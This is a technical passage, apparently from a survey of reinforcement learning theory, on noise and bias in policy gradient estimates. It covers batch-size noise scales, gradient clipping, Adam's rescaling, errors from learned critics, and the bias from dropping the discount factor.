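In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured the noise in gradient estimates for simulated robots trained with the widely used policy gradient algorithms PPO and TRPO. They froze the policy at several points in training, computed ten gradient estimates from separate data, and measured the cosine of the angle between every two estimates. They also compared the estimates with a reference gradient computed from ten million state-action pairs. Agreement was poor when each estimate used about 2,000 state-action pairs, which was typical for an update at the time, and some cosines were zero or negative. Agreement was worse on harder tasks and later in training, but the robots still kept improving.

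Wei and colleagues provide a formula that helps explain how this is possible. For a batch of B trajectories, the expected cosine with the true gradient is approximately

α/√(1 + κ/B),

where α is the cosine between the true gradient and the estimator's expected value. A step of fixed length η raises J by about η‖∇J‖ times this cosine, minus a curvature loss of at most Lη²/2. An average cosine of 0.1 therefore still gives a tenth of the gain of an exact gradient, if the steps are small enough. Larger batches push the cosine towards α but never above it, so α plays the same role for direction as the error floor does for the size of the gradient.

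They tested the formula on two simulated control tasks, using a reference gradient from about two million trajectories. The formula's median error was 0.003 on HalfCheetah, a running robot, and 0.015 on Pendulum. Lengthening the task from 5 to 200 steps raised the noise scale from 144 to 4,032 on HalfCheetah and from 13 to 533 on Pendulum. They prove that the variance grows at most in proportion to the number of steps when the total reward lies between 0 and 1, and at most in proportion to the cube of that number when rewards add up over the steps.

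Calculating a reference gradient for a large language model usually takes too much computation, so researchers rely on indirect measurements. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, recorded the length of the batch gradient while training a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO, which scores each response against others to the same prompt. If the gradient were pure noise, its length would fall in proportion to B^(−1/2), where B is the batch size. Between 64 and 1,024 prompts, with 8 responses each, the fitted exponent was −0.468. Going from 2,048 to 4,096 prompts multiplied the length by 0.823, compared with 0.707 for pure noise.

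The typical length of a batch gradient is proportional to √(1 + κ/B), where κ is the noise scale, so the ratio of 0.823 implies κ ≈ 3,700 prompts, or about 30,000 responses. With this κ, the exponent for the smaller batches should be about −0.46, which is close to the measured one. The estimate is rough because each batch size had its own training run, and so its own sequence of policies.

In *CaPtain*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) report a noise scale of about 9,500 episodes (lower confidence limit 3,300) for a 4-billion-parameter model that controls a robot by writing code. With 256 episodes per update, the cosine between consecutive updates was near zero. For noise scale κ and batch size B, the expected cosine between gradient estimates from two independent batches is about 1/(1 + κ/B), which is 0.03 here. They switched to 1,024 episodes per update, for which the formula gives 0.10.

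The table shows the cosine between a batch gradient and the estimator's expected value implied by these noise scales. It leaves out bias, which would lower the cosine with the true gradient further.

| Task | Noise scale | Cosine with 256 samples | Samples for a cosine of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 200 steps | 533 | 0.57 | 2,300 |
| HalfCheetah, 200 steps | 4,032 | 0.24 | 17,000 |
| Robot control by a 4B language model | 9,500 | 0.16 | 40,000 |
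| Mathematics with a 30B language model | about 30,000 (inferred) | 0.09 | 130,000 |

Other measurements on language models show weak signals in small samples. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) splits the sampled responses in half and compares the mean gradients of the two halves. For GPT-2, a small language model, the gradient was indistinguishable from noise at 256 responses, but a signal emerged as the number grew. For a language model that generates text through a continuous flow, the ordinary score-based estimate still looked like noise at 2,048. Agreement between the halves shows that an estimate is reproducible, not that it is unbiased. *GradAlign* (2026) uses gradient cosines to choose training problems for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Two sets of these cosines, computed from independent samples, had a correlation of 0.30 with 32 responses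 per problem and 0.79 with 512.

How a batch divides its responses among prompts can matter as well. With n prompts and m responses to each, the variance of the batch gradient is

(variance between prompts)/n + (variance within a prompt)/(nm).

If the total nm is fixed, using more responses per prompt increases the first term and leaves the second unchanged. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) confirms this increase on a 7-billion-parameter model and finds a larger effect when the prompts come from several subjects. Li and colleagues saw little difference in gradient length between 8 and 16 responses per prompt at the same total, which would make sense if most of the variance in their data lay within prompts.

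In *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023), the configurations that performed better on a simulated reaching task had gradient estimates further from the true gradient.

### Clipping turns noise into bias

Engineers often limit the damage from a noisy estimate by clipping it. Gradient-norm clipping leaves g unchanged if its length is at most c, and otherwise shortens it to length c:

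clip(g) = min(1, c/‖g‖) · g.

Clipping can reverse the direction of the expected gradient estimate. Suppose a gradient sample is −1 with probability 0.9 and +12 with probability 0.1, so its mean is +0.3. Clipping to length 1 reduces the rare sample to +1 and leaves the common one at −1, which changes the mean to −0.8. An action that usually gives a small negative reward and occasionally a large positive one can produce samples like these.

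The samples above arise at θ = −0.3 when J = −θ²/2 and the noise is −1.3 with probability 0.9 and +11.7 with probability 0.1. This noise has mean zero and standard deviation 3.9. With c = 1, clipped ascent moves away from the maximum at zero and fluctuates around θ = −1.19. Smaller steps reduce the fluctuations but not the displacement. The displacement is 0.74 with c = 5 and 0.19 with c = 10. It disappears once c reaches 11.7, because no sample at the maximum is then clipped.

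Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, determine how large this error can be. With exact gradients, clipping changes only the length of a step, so it can slow ascent down but not mislead it. With unbiased estimates of variance at most σ² and steps of at most 1/(9L), they prove that the smallest expected gradient norm over a run is at most of order

min{σ, σ²/c} + σ√(ηL) + √(F/(ηT)) + F/(ηTc).

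The first term is an error floor, and they construct objectives that show it is tight up to a constant. On these objectives, clipped ascent can come to rest only where the gradient norm is at least σ/12 for c up to 2σ, or at least σ²/(6c) for larger c. This agrees with their experiments, where smaller steps kept lowering the gradient norm without clipping but not with it.

Part of their proof fits directly into the earlier framework. Where the true gradient is no longer than c/2, the squared bias from clipping is at most

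8σ⁴/c² + (32σ⁴/c⁴)‖∇J‖².

This is an (m, ζ²) bound. If the clipping threshold c is at least 4σ, then m is at most 1/8. The additive part ζ² falls as c rises.

Unlike most of the biases considered so far, this one shrinks with larger batches, because it comes from noise. Averaging B samples before clipping divides the variance by B, which lowers the floor to order σ²/(Bc) once c exceeds σ/√B. In the example at θ = −0.3 with c = 1, the expected clipped gradient is −0.8 for single samples, 0.03 for batches of 10 and 0.29 for batches of 100. Larger batches do not reduce the bias if each sample is clipped before averaging, as in differentially private training, which limits how much any one data point can influence a model. In the example, the expected value then stays at −0.8 for any batch size.

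If the noise is symmetric, meaning that n and −n are equally likely, the expected clipped gradient also never points against the true one, and stationary points remain stationary. Koloskova and colleagues say that fully symmetric noise leaves the direction unchanged. This holds if the noise has the same distribution in every direction, but if it is much stronger along one axis, clipping can turn the expected step by up to 90 degrees. Policy gradient noise is often far from symmetric when successes are rare, though averaging over a batch makes it more symmetric.

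Another option is to raise the threshold during training. If c_t goes to infinity, the additive bias fades, and the floor disappears from the weighted average of squared gradients. This can work even when the variance is infinite, which can happen with unbounded rewards or importance ratios. If E‖g‖^q is at most M at every θ, for some q between 1 and 2, clipping keeps the second moment below M·c^(2−q) and adds a bias of at most M/c^(q−1). With steps of 1/t and a threshold of t^(1/4), the total effects of bias and noise are both finite, so the gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero. The ascent inequality gives no such guarantee without clipping, because the expected loss from noise in a single step would be infinite.

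### Adam's rescaling

Most deep learning code doesn't use plain ascent. It uses Adam, or its variant AdamW, which rescales each coordinate separately:

θ_i ← θ_i + η · m̂_i/√v̂_i.

Here m̂_i is a running average of recent gradient estimates and v̂_i is a running average of their squares. With common settings, the first average covers about the last 10 updates and the second about the last 1,000.

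The earlier theory allows a matrix to rescale an unbiased estimate if the matrix is uncorrelated with the current noise. Adam breaks this condition because the current estimate enters v̂. For the two-valued gradient sample, if neither average had any memory, Adam would keep only the sign of each sample, and the expected step would be −0.8η. If v̂ had a very long memory, the divisor would be nearly constant at 3.9, and the expected step would be +0.08η. Common settings are much closer to the long-memory case.

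Even without noise, a bias that is harmless for plain ascent can make Adam lower J. Suppose the gradient is 1 in one coordinate and 0.01 in each of 200 others, and the estimator has a bias of −0.02 in each of the 200, which reverses their sign. The squared bias is only 8% of the squared gradient, so plain ascent still raises J if its steps are small enough. But once its averages have settled, Adam moves every coordinate by the same amount η. The first coordinate then raises J by about η, while the others together lower it by about 2η. A bound on the total length of the bias therefore does not guarantee that Adam raises J.

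When rewards are rare, both of Adam's averages are close to zero after a long run of zero gradients. If one success then arrives, followed by more zeros, Adam moves every coordinate with a non-zero gradient by about 32η in total, almost regardless of the gradient's size. A single lucky or faulty reward can therefore have far more influence than in plain ascent.

The rescaling also helps in practice. In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, over 90% of the squared gradient length lay in 1% of the coordinates. Raw steps along a gradient that passes through the model's own generation process destroyed the policy, and AdamW's rescaling helped make these updates work.

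Adam also changes how the learning rate should depend on batch size. When noise dominates, √v̂ is proportional to 1/√B, so doubling the batch lengthens the expected step along the gradient by a factor of √2 while using twice as many samples. To keep progress per sample constant, η must also grow by a factor of √2. Li and colleagues used this square-root rule and found nearly identical learning curves per response for batches of 64 to 1,024 prompts. When they doubled the batch without changing η, training took 67% more responses to reach the same accuracy, somewhat more than the 41% expected from this scaling. Koloskova and colleagues caution that convergence results for Adam do not carry over directly to clipped ascent.

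## Learned critics and samples from one continuing trajectory

The estimators discussed so far start each update with fresh trajectories, so their noise has mean zero given θ. Many implementations instead continue a single trajectory and update θ after each step, which makes successive samples correlated. Many also replace sampled returns with a critic's output, so the critic's errors enter the gradient estimate. The size of both biases depends on how fast the policy changes.

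### Noise that the current state predicts

For a process that never restarts, the usual objective J is the long-run average reward per step. Let X_n be everything the algorithm stores at step n (state, action and any running totals), and let H_θ(X) be the gradient estimate it computes from X. If θ were held fixed, the average of these estimates would converge to h(θ), which is ∇J + b in the earlier notation. The noise, H_θ(X_{n+1}) − h(θ), generally has nonzero mean given X_n.

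Suppose the noise is x = +1 in one state and −1 in the other, and the process stays where it is with probability 0.95. After a +1, the expected next noise is 0.9, so almost all of it is predictable. Yet it averages out over time, and rewriting it makes this visible:

x_{n+1} = [10x_{n+1} − 9x_n] + [9x_n − 9x_{n+1}].

The first bracket has mean zero given x_n, so it behaves like ordinary noise, with variance 19 instead of 1. The second bracket telescopes, so its sum over any number of steps is 9 times the difference between the first and last x, and this sum never exceeds 18. About 19 of these correlated samples are as informative as one independent sample, but they cause no lasting bias.

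Karimi, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Stochastic Approximation Scheme*, apply the same rewriting while θ changes at every step. They look for a function u_θ that solves the Poisson equation

u_θ(x) − P_θu_θ(x) = H_θ(x) − h(θ),

where P_θu_θ(x) is the expected value of u_θ one step after x. The solution adds up all the expected future excess of H_θ over its average, starting from x. In the example it is 10x. The noise then equals

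[u_θ(X_{n+1}) − P_θu_θ(X_n)] + [P_θu_θ(X_n) − P_θu_θ(X_{n+1})],

and again the first bracket has mean zero. The second no longer telescopes exactly, because θ, and with it u_θ, is slightly different at the next step. If P_θu_θ is Lipschitz in θ, the mismatch is of order η. The ascent inequality multiplies it by another η, so correlation adds terms of order η², the same order as the loss from ordinary noise.

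### The theorem of Karimi and colleagues

For the bias that remains in h, they require

c₀ + c₁⟨∇J, h⟩ ≥ ‖h‖²

at every θ, with c₀ ≥ 0 and c₁ > 0. (They minimise a function V, which is −J here, and the condition keeps its form.) With c₁ = 2, the identity behind the ascent inequality turns this into ‖b‖² ≤ ‖∇J‖² + c₀. That is the bound of Ajalloeian and Stich with m = 1, a value their own theorem excludes.

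The theorem can afford this because it bounds h instead of the gradient. If the output is an iterate θ_N, drawn with probability proportional to its step size, and the steps shrink like 1/√n, then after n steps

E‖h(θ_N)‖² = O(c₀ + log n/√n).

An estimator that always returns zero meets the condition with c₀ = 0, so the conclusion holds for it but is useless. A second condition, ‖∇J‖ ≤ d₀ + d₁‖h‖, extends the result to the gradient. Karimi and colleagues get the same rate for independent samples and show by example that log n/√n cannot be improved for this scheme. Tadić and Doucet had earlier analyzed the same kind of noise, but their result is asymptotic and covers only runs whose iterates stay bounded. The newer theorem assumes bounded updates instead.

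The constants depend on how quickly the process approaches its long-run distribution. For policy gradients, the theorem assumes that under every policy in the class, the distance to that distribution after n steps shrinks at least as fast as ρⁿ, for one fixed ρ below 1. This can fail even with two states, although Karimi and colleagues say that it essentially holds when states and actions are finite. If the policy switches state with probability p and otherwise stays, the rate is |1−2p|. At p = 0.01 the rate is 0.98, and it takes 99 correlated samples to match the information in one independent sample. A softmax policy can make p arbitrarily close to zero, so no single ρ below 1 works for all policy parameters θ.

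Hamza and Chen (2026), in *Achieving ε⁻² Sample Complexity for Single-Loop Actor-Critic under Minimal Assumptions*, call such assumptions circular, because checking them requires control over the same sequence of policies whose convergence is in question. One way to avoid the circularity is to confine the softmax parameters to a box, as *Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2026) does in its actor-critic example. Every action then keeps some minimum probability, but ascent can do no better than the best policy inside the box.

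### Forgetting old actions

With average reward, an action can affect rewards arbitrarily far in the future. The exact gradient is Σ_i C_i, where C_i is the long-run average of the current reward times the score of the action taken i steps earlier. The online method of Baxter and Bartlett keeps a running total G of past scores, called a trace, and shrinks it by a factor λ at every step:

G ← λG + ∇log π_θ(a|s), then θ ← θ + η r G.

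The trace method's average direction is Σ_i λ^i C_i, so its bias is −Σ_i (1−λ^i)C_i. This bias can be nonzero even where the true gradient is zero. Suppose an action brings a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of −1 ten steps later. The true gradient is zero, but the trace method gives 1 − λ¹⁰, which is 0.65 at λ = 0.9, 0.096 at λ = 0.99 and 0.01 at λ = 0.999.

Karimi and colleagues prove that the bias is at most (1−λ)Γ, where Γ is proportional to 1/(1−ρ)². Their condition therefore holds with c₁ = 2 and c₀ = (1−λ)²Γ², and the expected squared gradient is of order

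(1−λ)²Γ² + log n/((1−max{ρ,λ})√n).

Once λ is above ρ, dividing 1−λ by 10 divides the error floor by 100 but multiplies the second term by 10. Bringing that term back down takes 100 times as many steps, ignoring the logarithm. With the paper's own constants, the run may have to be 10,000 times as long, because the trace can reach a length of order 1/(1−λ) and using this as the limit on update size in the general theorem makes the second term grow at least as fast as 1/(1−λ)².

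### How a critic's error reaches the actor

A trace waits for rewards to arrive. A critic predicts them. Let Q(s,a) be the true expected future reward after action a in state s, and Q_w(s,a) the critic's estimate, with adjustable parameters w. In the discounted setting the exact gradient is

∇J = E[ Σ_k γ^k ∇log π_θ(a_k|s_k) Q(s_k,a_k) ].

An actor-critic method trains a policy (the actor) using a learned critic Q_w in place of the true Q. The resulting bias is the policy gradient expression with Q replaced by the error Q_w − Q. An error that depends only on the state adds no bias, because the score has mean zero in each state, so the bias comes only from errors in the differences between action values.

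In this version of the two-action bandit, the two rewards differ by 0.2, so the true gradient is 0.2·p(1−p). The table shows what happens when the critic's estimate of that difference is off by a fixed amount.

| Error in the difference | Expected estimate | m | Effect on ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 0.3·p(1−p) | 0.25 | Half as fast again |
| −0.1 | 0.1·p(1−p) | 0.25 | Half the speed |
| −0.2 | 0 | 1 | No movement on average |
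| −0.3 | −0.1·p(1−p) | 2.25 | Towards the worse action |

None of these errors creates a floor as long as m is below 1. The critic's error stays the same size, but the estimator multiplies it by p(1−p), the same factor that makes the gradient vanish as the policy settles on one action. Ascent stalled in the first bandit example because the constant shift of −0.09 had no such factor.

This protection depends on having one state. Suppose there are two equally common states, and in each the better action gives a reward of 0.2 and the other gives 0. The policy picks the better action with probability σ(θ) in the first state and σ(2−θ) in the second, so raising θ helps in one and hurts in the other. The return is highest at θ = 1, where the two effects balance. If the critic's estimate of the difference in reward is 0.1 too low in the first state only, the expected gradient estimate at θ = 1 is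 −0.0098, and ascent stops at about θ = 0.22. The true gradient there is 0.012, and the return is 3.5% below its maximum. Large policies share parameters among many states, so their critics usually produce additive bias as well as relative bias.

Sampling more actions in each state does not remove the error that comes from the critic. Petit and colleagues average the critic's output over N sampled actions in each state, and they bound the mean squared error of the gradient estimate by the critic's mean squared error times a constant, plus a term that shrinks like 1/N. When they measured the error on a simulated pendulum-balancing task for N up to 512, it fell like 1/N towards a positive level, which they attribute to the critic. Some of that remaining error may instead come from variation between sampled states, which their bound leaves out and which extra actions in each state do not reduce.

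### Learning the critic from its own predictions

The simplest way to train a critic is to fit it to observed returns. Temporal-difference learning, or TD, does not wait for the full return. It compares the critic's estimate V_w(s) of the value of a state with the next reward plus the estimate for the next state:

δ = r + γV_w(s′) − V_w(s).

TD(0) updates a linear critic V_w(s) = φ(s)ᵀw, where φ(s) is a fixed feature vector, by w ← w + βδφ(s). The actor can use the same TD error δ in its own update, θ ← θ + ηδ∇log π_θ(a|s), because if V_w is exact, the mean of δ after an action is that action's advantage over the policy's average. With average reward, the algorithm drops γ and subtracts a running estimate of J from r.

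If e(s) is the critic's error in state s, the error in δ is γe(s′) − e(s). The term −e(s) depends only on the current state, so it does not affect the expected gradient. The next-state term γe(s′) biases the gradient only to the extent that it depends on the action.

Generalized advantage estimation reduces this further by adding up later values of δ with weights (γλ)^l. This λ is a different parameter from the trace's, though it too trades bias against variance. Most of the errors cancel between neighbouring terms, and the remaining error in the advantage is

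−e(s_t) + γ(1−λ) Σ_l (γλ)^l e(s_{t+l+1}).

At λ = 1 only the term −e(s_t) remains, so the critic acts only as a baseline and adds no bias. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this cancellation, and in its two-step test problem the critic's contribution to the bias disappeared at λ = 1. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the reduction in bias depends on how long an action keeps influencing the critic's errors. If the action affects only the error in the next state, the bias in the advantage is about 5% of that error. If the effect lasts indefinitely, the bias can reach 83% of the error.

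### A critic that cannot represent the true values

Even with unlimited data, a critic with fixed features may be unable to match the true values. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Finite-Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor-Critic Methods*, use ε_app for an upper bound on the root-mean-square error, over the states the policy visits, of the critic that TD(0) converges to. In the average-reward setting, the expected product of e(s′) and the score has length at most G·ε_app, where G² again bounds the score's mean squared length. This bias is additive, so it adds a term of G²ε_app² to Ajalloeian and Stich's bound on the squared gradient norm, and this term does not vanish with more iterations.

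TD may not find the best critic that its features allow. With discounting, a standard contraction argument bounds its error by 1/√(1−γ²) times the smallest achievable error, a factor of about 7 at γ = 0.99.

A poor choice of features can stop learning. Suppose the two actions give no immediate reward but lead to different states, one with a value 0.2 higher than the other. If the critic has the same features for both states, δ has the same mean after either action, so the expected gradient estimate is zero at every θ. This is the m = 1 case in the table, caused here by the features alone.

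Richard Sutton and colleagues showed in 1999 that features of a particular kind remove the floor. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis for Single-Loop (Natural) Actor-Critic with Compatible Function Approximation*, analyse an algorithm built on them. The critic's features are the scores themselves, ψ(s,a) = ∇log π_θ(a|s), and w minimises the mean squared difference between Q and ψᵀw under the current policy. At the minimum, the remaining error is uncorrelated with every feature:

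E[ψ(Q − ψᵀw)] = 0, and therefore E[ψψᵀw] = E[ψQ] = ∇J.

The critic may be wrong nearly everywhere, but its errors lie in directions that do not affect the gradient. On the bandit, the fitted w is exactly 0.2, the difference between the rewards.

This exactness holds for the least-squares fit, which requires the true Q. Wang and colleagues use TD over k steps instead, and prove that its solution differs from the least-squares fit by an amount proportional to ρ^k. With ρ = 0.9, about 66 steps reduce ρ^k to a thousandth. They also assume that the smallest eigenvalue of E[ψψᵀ] stays above a fixed positive number. On the bandit this matrix is the single number p(1−p), which goes to zero as ascent succeeds and the policy becomes certain, so the assumption fails. Wang and colleagues suggest adding a small penalty on w, which removes the need for this assumption but brings back some bias. Petit and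 colleagues point out that the compatibility condition is hard to meet with nonlinear critics.

Fixed features need a similar assumption. Wu and colleagues require the matrix A = E[φ(s)(φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀ] to be negative definite for every policy, with a uniform margin, as do Chen and Zhao (2022) in *Finite-Time Analysis of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic*. A table with one entry per state satisfies this with discounting if the policy explores everything, but not in the average-reward setting of Chen and Zhao's paper, although they say it does. In that setting, adding the same constant to every entry of the table leaves φ(s′)ᵀw − φ(s)ᵀw unchanged, so A maps the vector of ones to zero and is not negative definite. Hamza and Chen note more generally that these results do not carry over to tables. Using scores as features avoids the problem, because a combination of scores has mean zero in every state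 and so cannot be a non-zero constant.

### How fast the critic must learn

The critic's target moves whenever the policy changes. The safest arrangement is a nested loop, in which the algorithm freezes the policy, trains the critic for K steps, and only then updates θ. Mu and Klabjan prove that with K steps of size 1/√K, the mean squared error of TD(0) is of order 1/√K, with an extra term of order 1/K because the data do not start from the new policy's long-run distribution. Under this bound, halving the critic's bias takes 16 times as many critic steps. They assume that the features can represent the true values, so the error goes to zero as K grows, but their guarantee of escaping saddle points requires about ε⁻⁸ critic steps per policy update. Chen and Zhao question whether the critic needs to be so accurate for each policy, since the algorithm passes through many of them.

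Two-timescale methods update the actor and critic at every step, but give the actor a much smaller step size, η, than the critic's β. Over T steps, the initial return gap contributes 1/(ηT) to the error, the critic's noise contributes β, and the critic's lag behind its moving target contributes (η/β)². If η = T^(−3/5) and β = T^(−2/5), all three terms are of order T^(−2/5). Reducing the squared gradient norm to ε above any error floor then takes ε^(−2.5) samples, up to logarithmic factors. Wu and colleagues prove this rate for data from one trajectory. *Non-asymptotic Convergence Analysis of Two Time-scale (Natural) Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2020) independently proves the same rate for an algorithm that runs a fresh episode for each critic update.

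The lag term in this calculation assumes that the policy keeps moving at full speed. In fact the mean movement slows down as the gradient shrinks, and the lag shrinks with it. Suppose J = −θ²/2 and the critic is a single number w that learns the gradient −θ directly:

w ← w + β(−θ − w), θ ← θ + ηw.

If β = 10η and both are small, w soon settles at about −1.13θ. This is 13% larger in magnitude than the true gradient, −θ, because w still reflects earlier values of θ that were further from the maximum. At β = 100η the excess is 1%. In both cases the error is a fixed fraction of the gradient, so the bias is relative and does not stop the gradient from converging to zero.

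Single-timescale methods keep η/β constant. The critic's lag then contributes a small multiple of the squared gradient, which the proof can absorb if the ratio is small enough. The remaining error terms are 1/(ηT) and β. Both are of order T^(−1/2) when the two step sizes are, so reducing the bound to ε takes on the order of ε⁻² samples. Chen and Zhao prove this rate for a single trajectory, up to logarithmic factors that come from the correlation between samples and disappear when the samples are independent.

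### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly weakened the assumptions or covered algorithms closer to those in use. *Convergence of an actor-critic gradient flow for entropy regularised MDPs* (2025) studies the limit of infinitely small steps for an objective that rewards randomness in the policy. The policy approaches the optimum exponentially fast, up to an error from the imperfect critic. Running the critic much faster than the actor controls this error.

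*Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (2025) keeps two timescales because a proof of long-run stability depends on them. Its step sizes differ only by a factor that is a power of a logarithm, so it achieves the single-timescale rate up to logarithmic factors.

Su and colleagues analyse PPO together with its critic, including clipping and the repeated use of data. They bound the gradient and the critic's error jointly. Because each affects the other, both bounds contain the factor 1/(1−q), where q is proportional to (η/β)² and must be below 1. If every other constant is 1 and λ = 0, then q is about 1,600(η/β)², so the critic's step β must be more than 40 times the actor's step η. This requirement is sufficient but far from necessary. The one-number critic above converges at any ratio if the steps are small, although it oscillates once η exceeds β/4. At λ = 1, q is zero and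 the critic's speed no longer affects the bound on the gradient. The theorem assumes that the critic can represent the true values, and Su and colleagues say that it does not cover unrestricted neural networks.

Two other results concern the return itself, for problems small enough to store a value for every state and action. Kumar, Dahan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Sample Complexity for Single Time-Scale Actor-Critic with Momentum*, reach a policy within ε of optimal using on the order of ε⁻² samples, compared with ε⁻³ for the best earlier single-timescale result. They use momentum to reduce the critic's noise. They also draw the samples for each critic update at random from a small store of recent samples, because momentum alone is not enough when the changing policy keeps shifting the sample distribution.

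Hamza and Chen reach ε⁻² up to logarithms, for the last iterate rather than an average. They remove the circular assumption by collecting the data with a separate, fixed policy. They require only that some policy makes every state reachable from every other, and they show that without such a policy, no algorithm can keep revisiting every state along a single trajectory. Their actor moves part of the way towards a policy computed from the critic, using natural policy gradient or a form of policy iteration, instead of following the plain gradient.

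| Result | Critic | What is at most ε | Samples, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Fixed linear features | Squared gradient, above a floor | ε^(−2.5) |
| Chen and Zhao | Fixed linear features | Squared gradient, above any floor from the features | ε⁻² |
| Wang and colleagues | Scores as features | Squared gradient | ε⁻² |
| *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* | Learned on a second timescale | Critic's mean squared error | ε⁻² |
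| Su and colleagues | Able to represent the true values | Squared gradient and critic's squared error | ε^(−3.5) trajectories |
| Kumar and colleagues | Table | Gap to the optimal return | ε⁻² |
| Hamza and Chen | Table | Gap to the optimal return | ε⁻² |

The exponents are not directly comparable, because some theorems bound the squared gradient and others bound the gap between the return and the optimum. Su and colleagues also count whole trajectories, and their exponent is higher because their batches have to grow with the length of the run. Counted in updates, their rate is ε^(−2.5), the same as for Wu and colleagues. For someone training a large neural network, the critic's floor probably matters more than any of these exponents. The theorems without a floor either assume it is zero, require a critic that stores a separate value for every state and action, or require one built from the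 policy's own scores.

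## Dropping the discount factor: an update that is the gradient of no objective

A perfect critic would remove the critic's bias, but most policy gradient code has another bias that would remain. The exact gradient formula in the previous section contains the discount factor twice. Inside Q(s_t,a_t), it discounts later rewards, counting time from the action at step t. The outer factor γ^t, which multiplies the whole term for that action, discounts the action itself, counting from the start of the trajectory. Programmers usually keep the discounting inside Q and omit the outer factor, so the expected update is

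h(θ) = E[ Σ_t ∇log π_θ(a_t|s_t) Q(s_t,a_t) ].

One reason for dropping the outer factor is convenience. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, explain that many programs store steps in a buffer and sample from it uniformly, which gives late steps as much weight as early ones. Another reason is that keeping the factor wastes data, since at γ = 0.99 it would reduce the weight of step 500 to 0.7%. Thomas (2014), in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, derived versions of several algorithms with the factor restored, but recommended them only when maximising the discounted return is "absolutely critical".

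Thomas left open whether h is, in general, the gradient of some other objective. Nota and Thomas (2020) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that it isn't. If it were, the algorithm would be maximising that objective, and every theorem about unbiased estimates would apply to it. The account below follows the October 2026 revision of the paper, which states the results more carefully.

### Why no objective fits

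Their example has the same structure as the earlier counterexample to concavity, in which the policy earns a reward only by choosing correctly in two successive states. The reward is 1, a wrong choice ends the episode, and the probabilities of choosing correctly are σ(θ₁) and σ(θ₂). In the first state the correct action has value γσ(θ₂) and the other has value 0. In the second state, which the policy reaches with probability σ(θ₁), the values are 1 and 0. The expected update is therefore

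h(θ) = ( γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂), σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) ).

The factor γ appears in both components of the discounted return's gradient, in neither component of the undiscounted return's gradient, and in only the first component of the update.

If h were the gradient of a function, differentiating its first component by θ₂ would give the same result as differentiating its second by θ₁, because the order of differentiation does not matter. But the two results are γσ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) and σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂). They differ by

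(1−γ)σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂),

which is positive everywhere when γ is below 1. So no function has h as its gradient, even on a small region.

Integrating h around a closed loop shows the same contradiction. The loop raises the first probability from 1/4 to 3/4, raises the second from 1/4 to 3/4, then lowers the first back to 1/4 and finally the second. The integral of h along this path is (1−γ)/4. An objective with gradient h would therefore have to be (1−γ)/4 higher at the end of the loop than at the start, although both are the same point.

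The missing piece has a general form. Nota and Thomas show that

h(θ) = Σ_s d(s)∇V(s), where d(s) = Pr(s_0 = s) + (1−γ) Σ_{t≥1} Pr(s_t = s)

and V is the discounted value of a state. Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, adds that Σ_s d(s)V(s) is exactly the undiscounted return. Differentiating this sum by the product rule gives h plus a second term, Σ_s V(s)∇d(s). The update therefore includes the effect of the policy on the value of each state but leaves out its effect on which states come up. *Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) draws the same conclusion about removing γ^t.

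In the two-state example, the update still approaches the best policy, because both components of h are positive and ascent therefore raises both probabilities. Its bias as an estimate of the discounted return's gradient is at most (1−γ)/γ times the size of that gradient, which at γ = 0.99 gives a relative bias with m of about 0.0001. Nota and Thomas point out that the expected update of TD(0) isn't generally a gradient either, yet it converges under standard conditions with a linear critic and a fixed policy.

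### Ascent in exactly the wrong direction

The update does much worse in their other example. Every episode passes through the same two states and then ends with a large reward or penalty. In the first state, action 1 earns 1 and action 2 earns −1. In the second, action 1 earns −2 but leads to a reward of 100, while action 2 earns 2 but leads to −100. The policy has a single parameter θ and picks action 1 with probability p = σ(θ) in every state. Always choosing action 1 is best with or without discounting.

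Set γ = 0, so that only immediate rewards count. The discounted return is then the expected first reward, 2p − 1, and its gradient is 2p(1−p). The update without the outer factor also includes the second state, where action 1 looks worse by 4:

h(θ) = 2p(1−p) − 4p(1−p) = −2p(1−p).

This is the true gradient with its sign reversed. It also has the opposite sign to the undiscounted gradient, 198p(1−p). From any starting point, exact updates lower θ at every step. If the step sizes have an infinite sum, θ decreases without bound, because h is not zero at any finite θ. So p goes to 0, and the returns approach −1 with discounting and −99 without, the lowest that any policy can get.

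Dropping the discount factor, a common shortcut in code, here produces the reversed gradient that Demidovich and colleagues used as a counterexample. The bias is −2∇J, so m = 4, which is above the ascent theorem's limit of 1. Larger batches only make the updates follow h = −∇J more closely, and smaller steps only slow the decrease in J.

In the second example h is a gradient, because every continuous update with one parameter is the gradient of some function. The update fails because its objective, 1 − 2p, is the negative of the discounted return. This defect is separate from the one in the first example, where the update has no objective but still works.

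A discount factor of zero is extreme, and in this example any γ above 0.01 would make the update point the right way. Nota and Thomas say that similar examples exist at γ = 0.99 or higher if episodes are long. One can be built as follows. Let the policy again use the same p in every state. At the first step, action 1 earns 2 more than action 2. At each of the next 1,000 steps it earns 0.01 less, but brings an extra 0.02 another 1,000 steps later. At γ = 0.99 the three directions are

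- discounted gradient: 1.01·p(1−p)
- undiscounted gradient: 12·p(1−p)
- update without the outer factor: −8·p(1−p).

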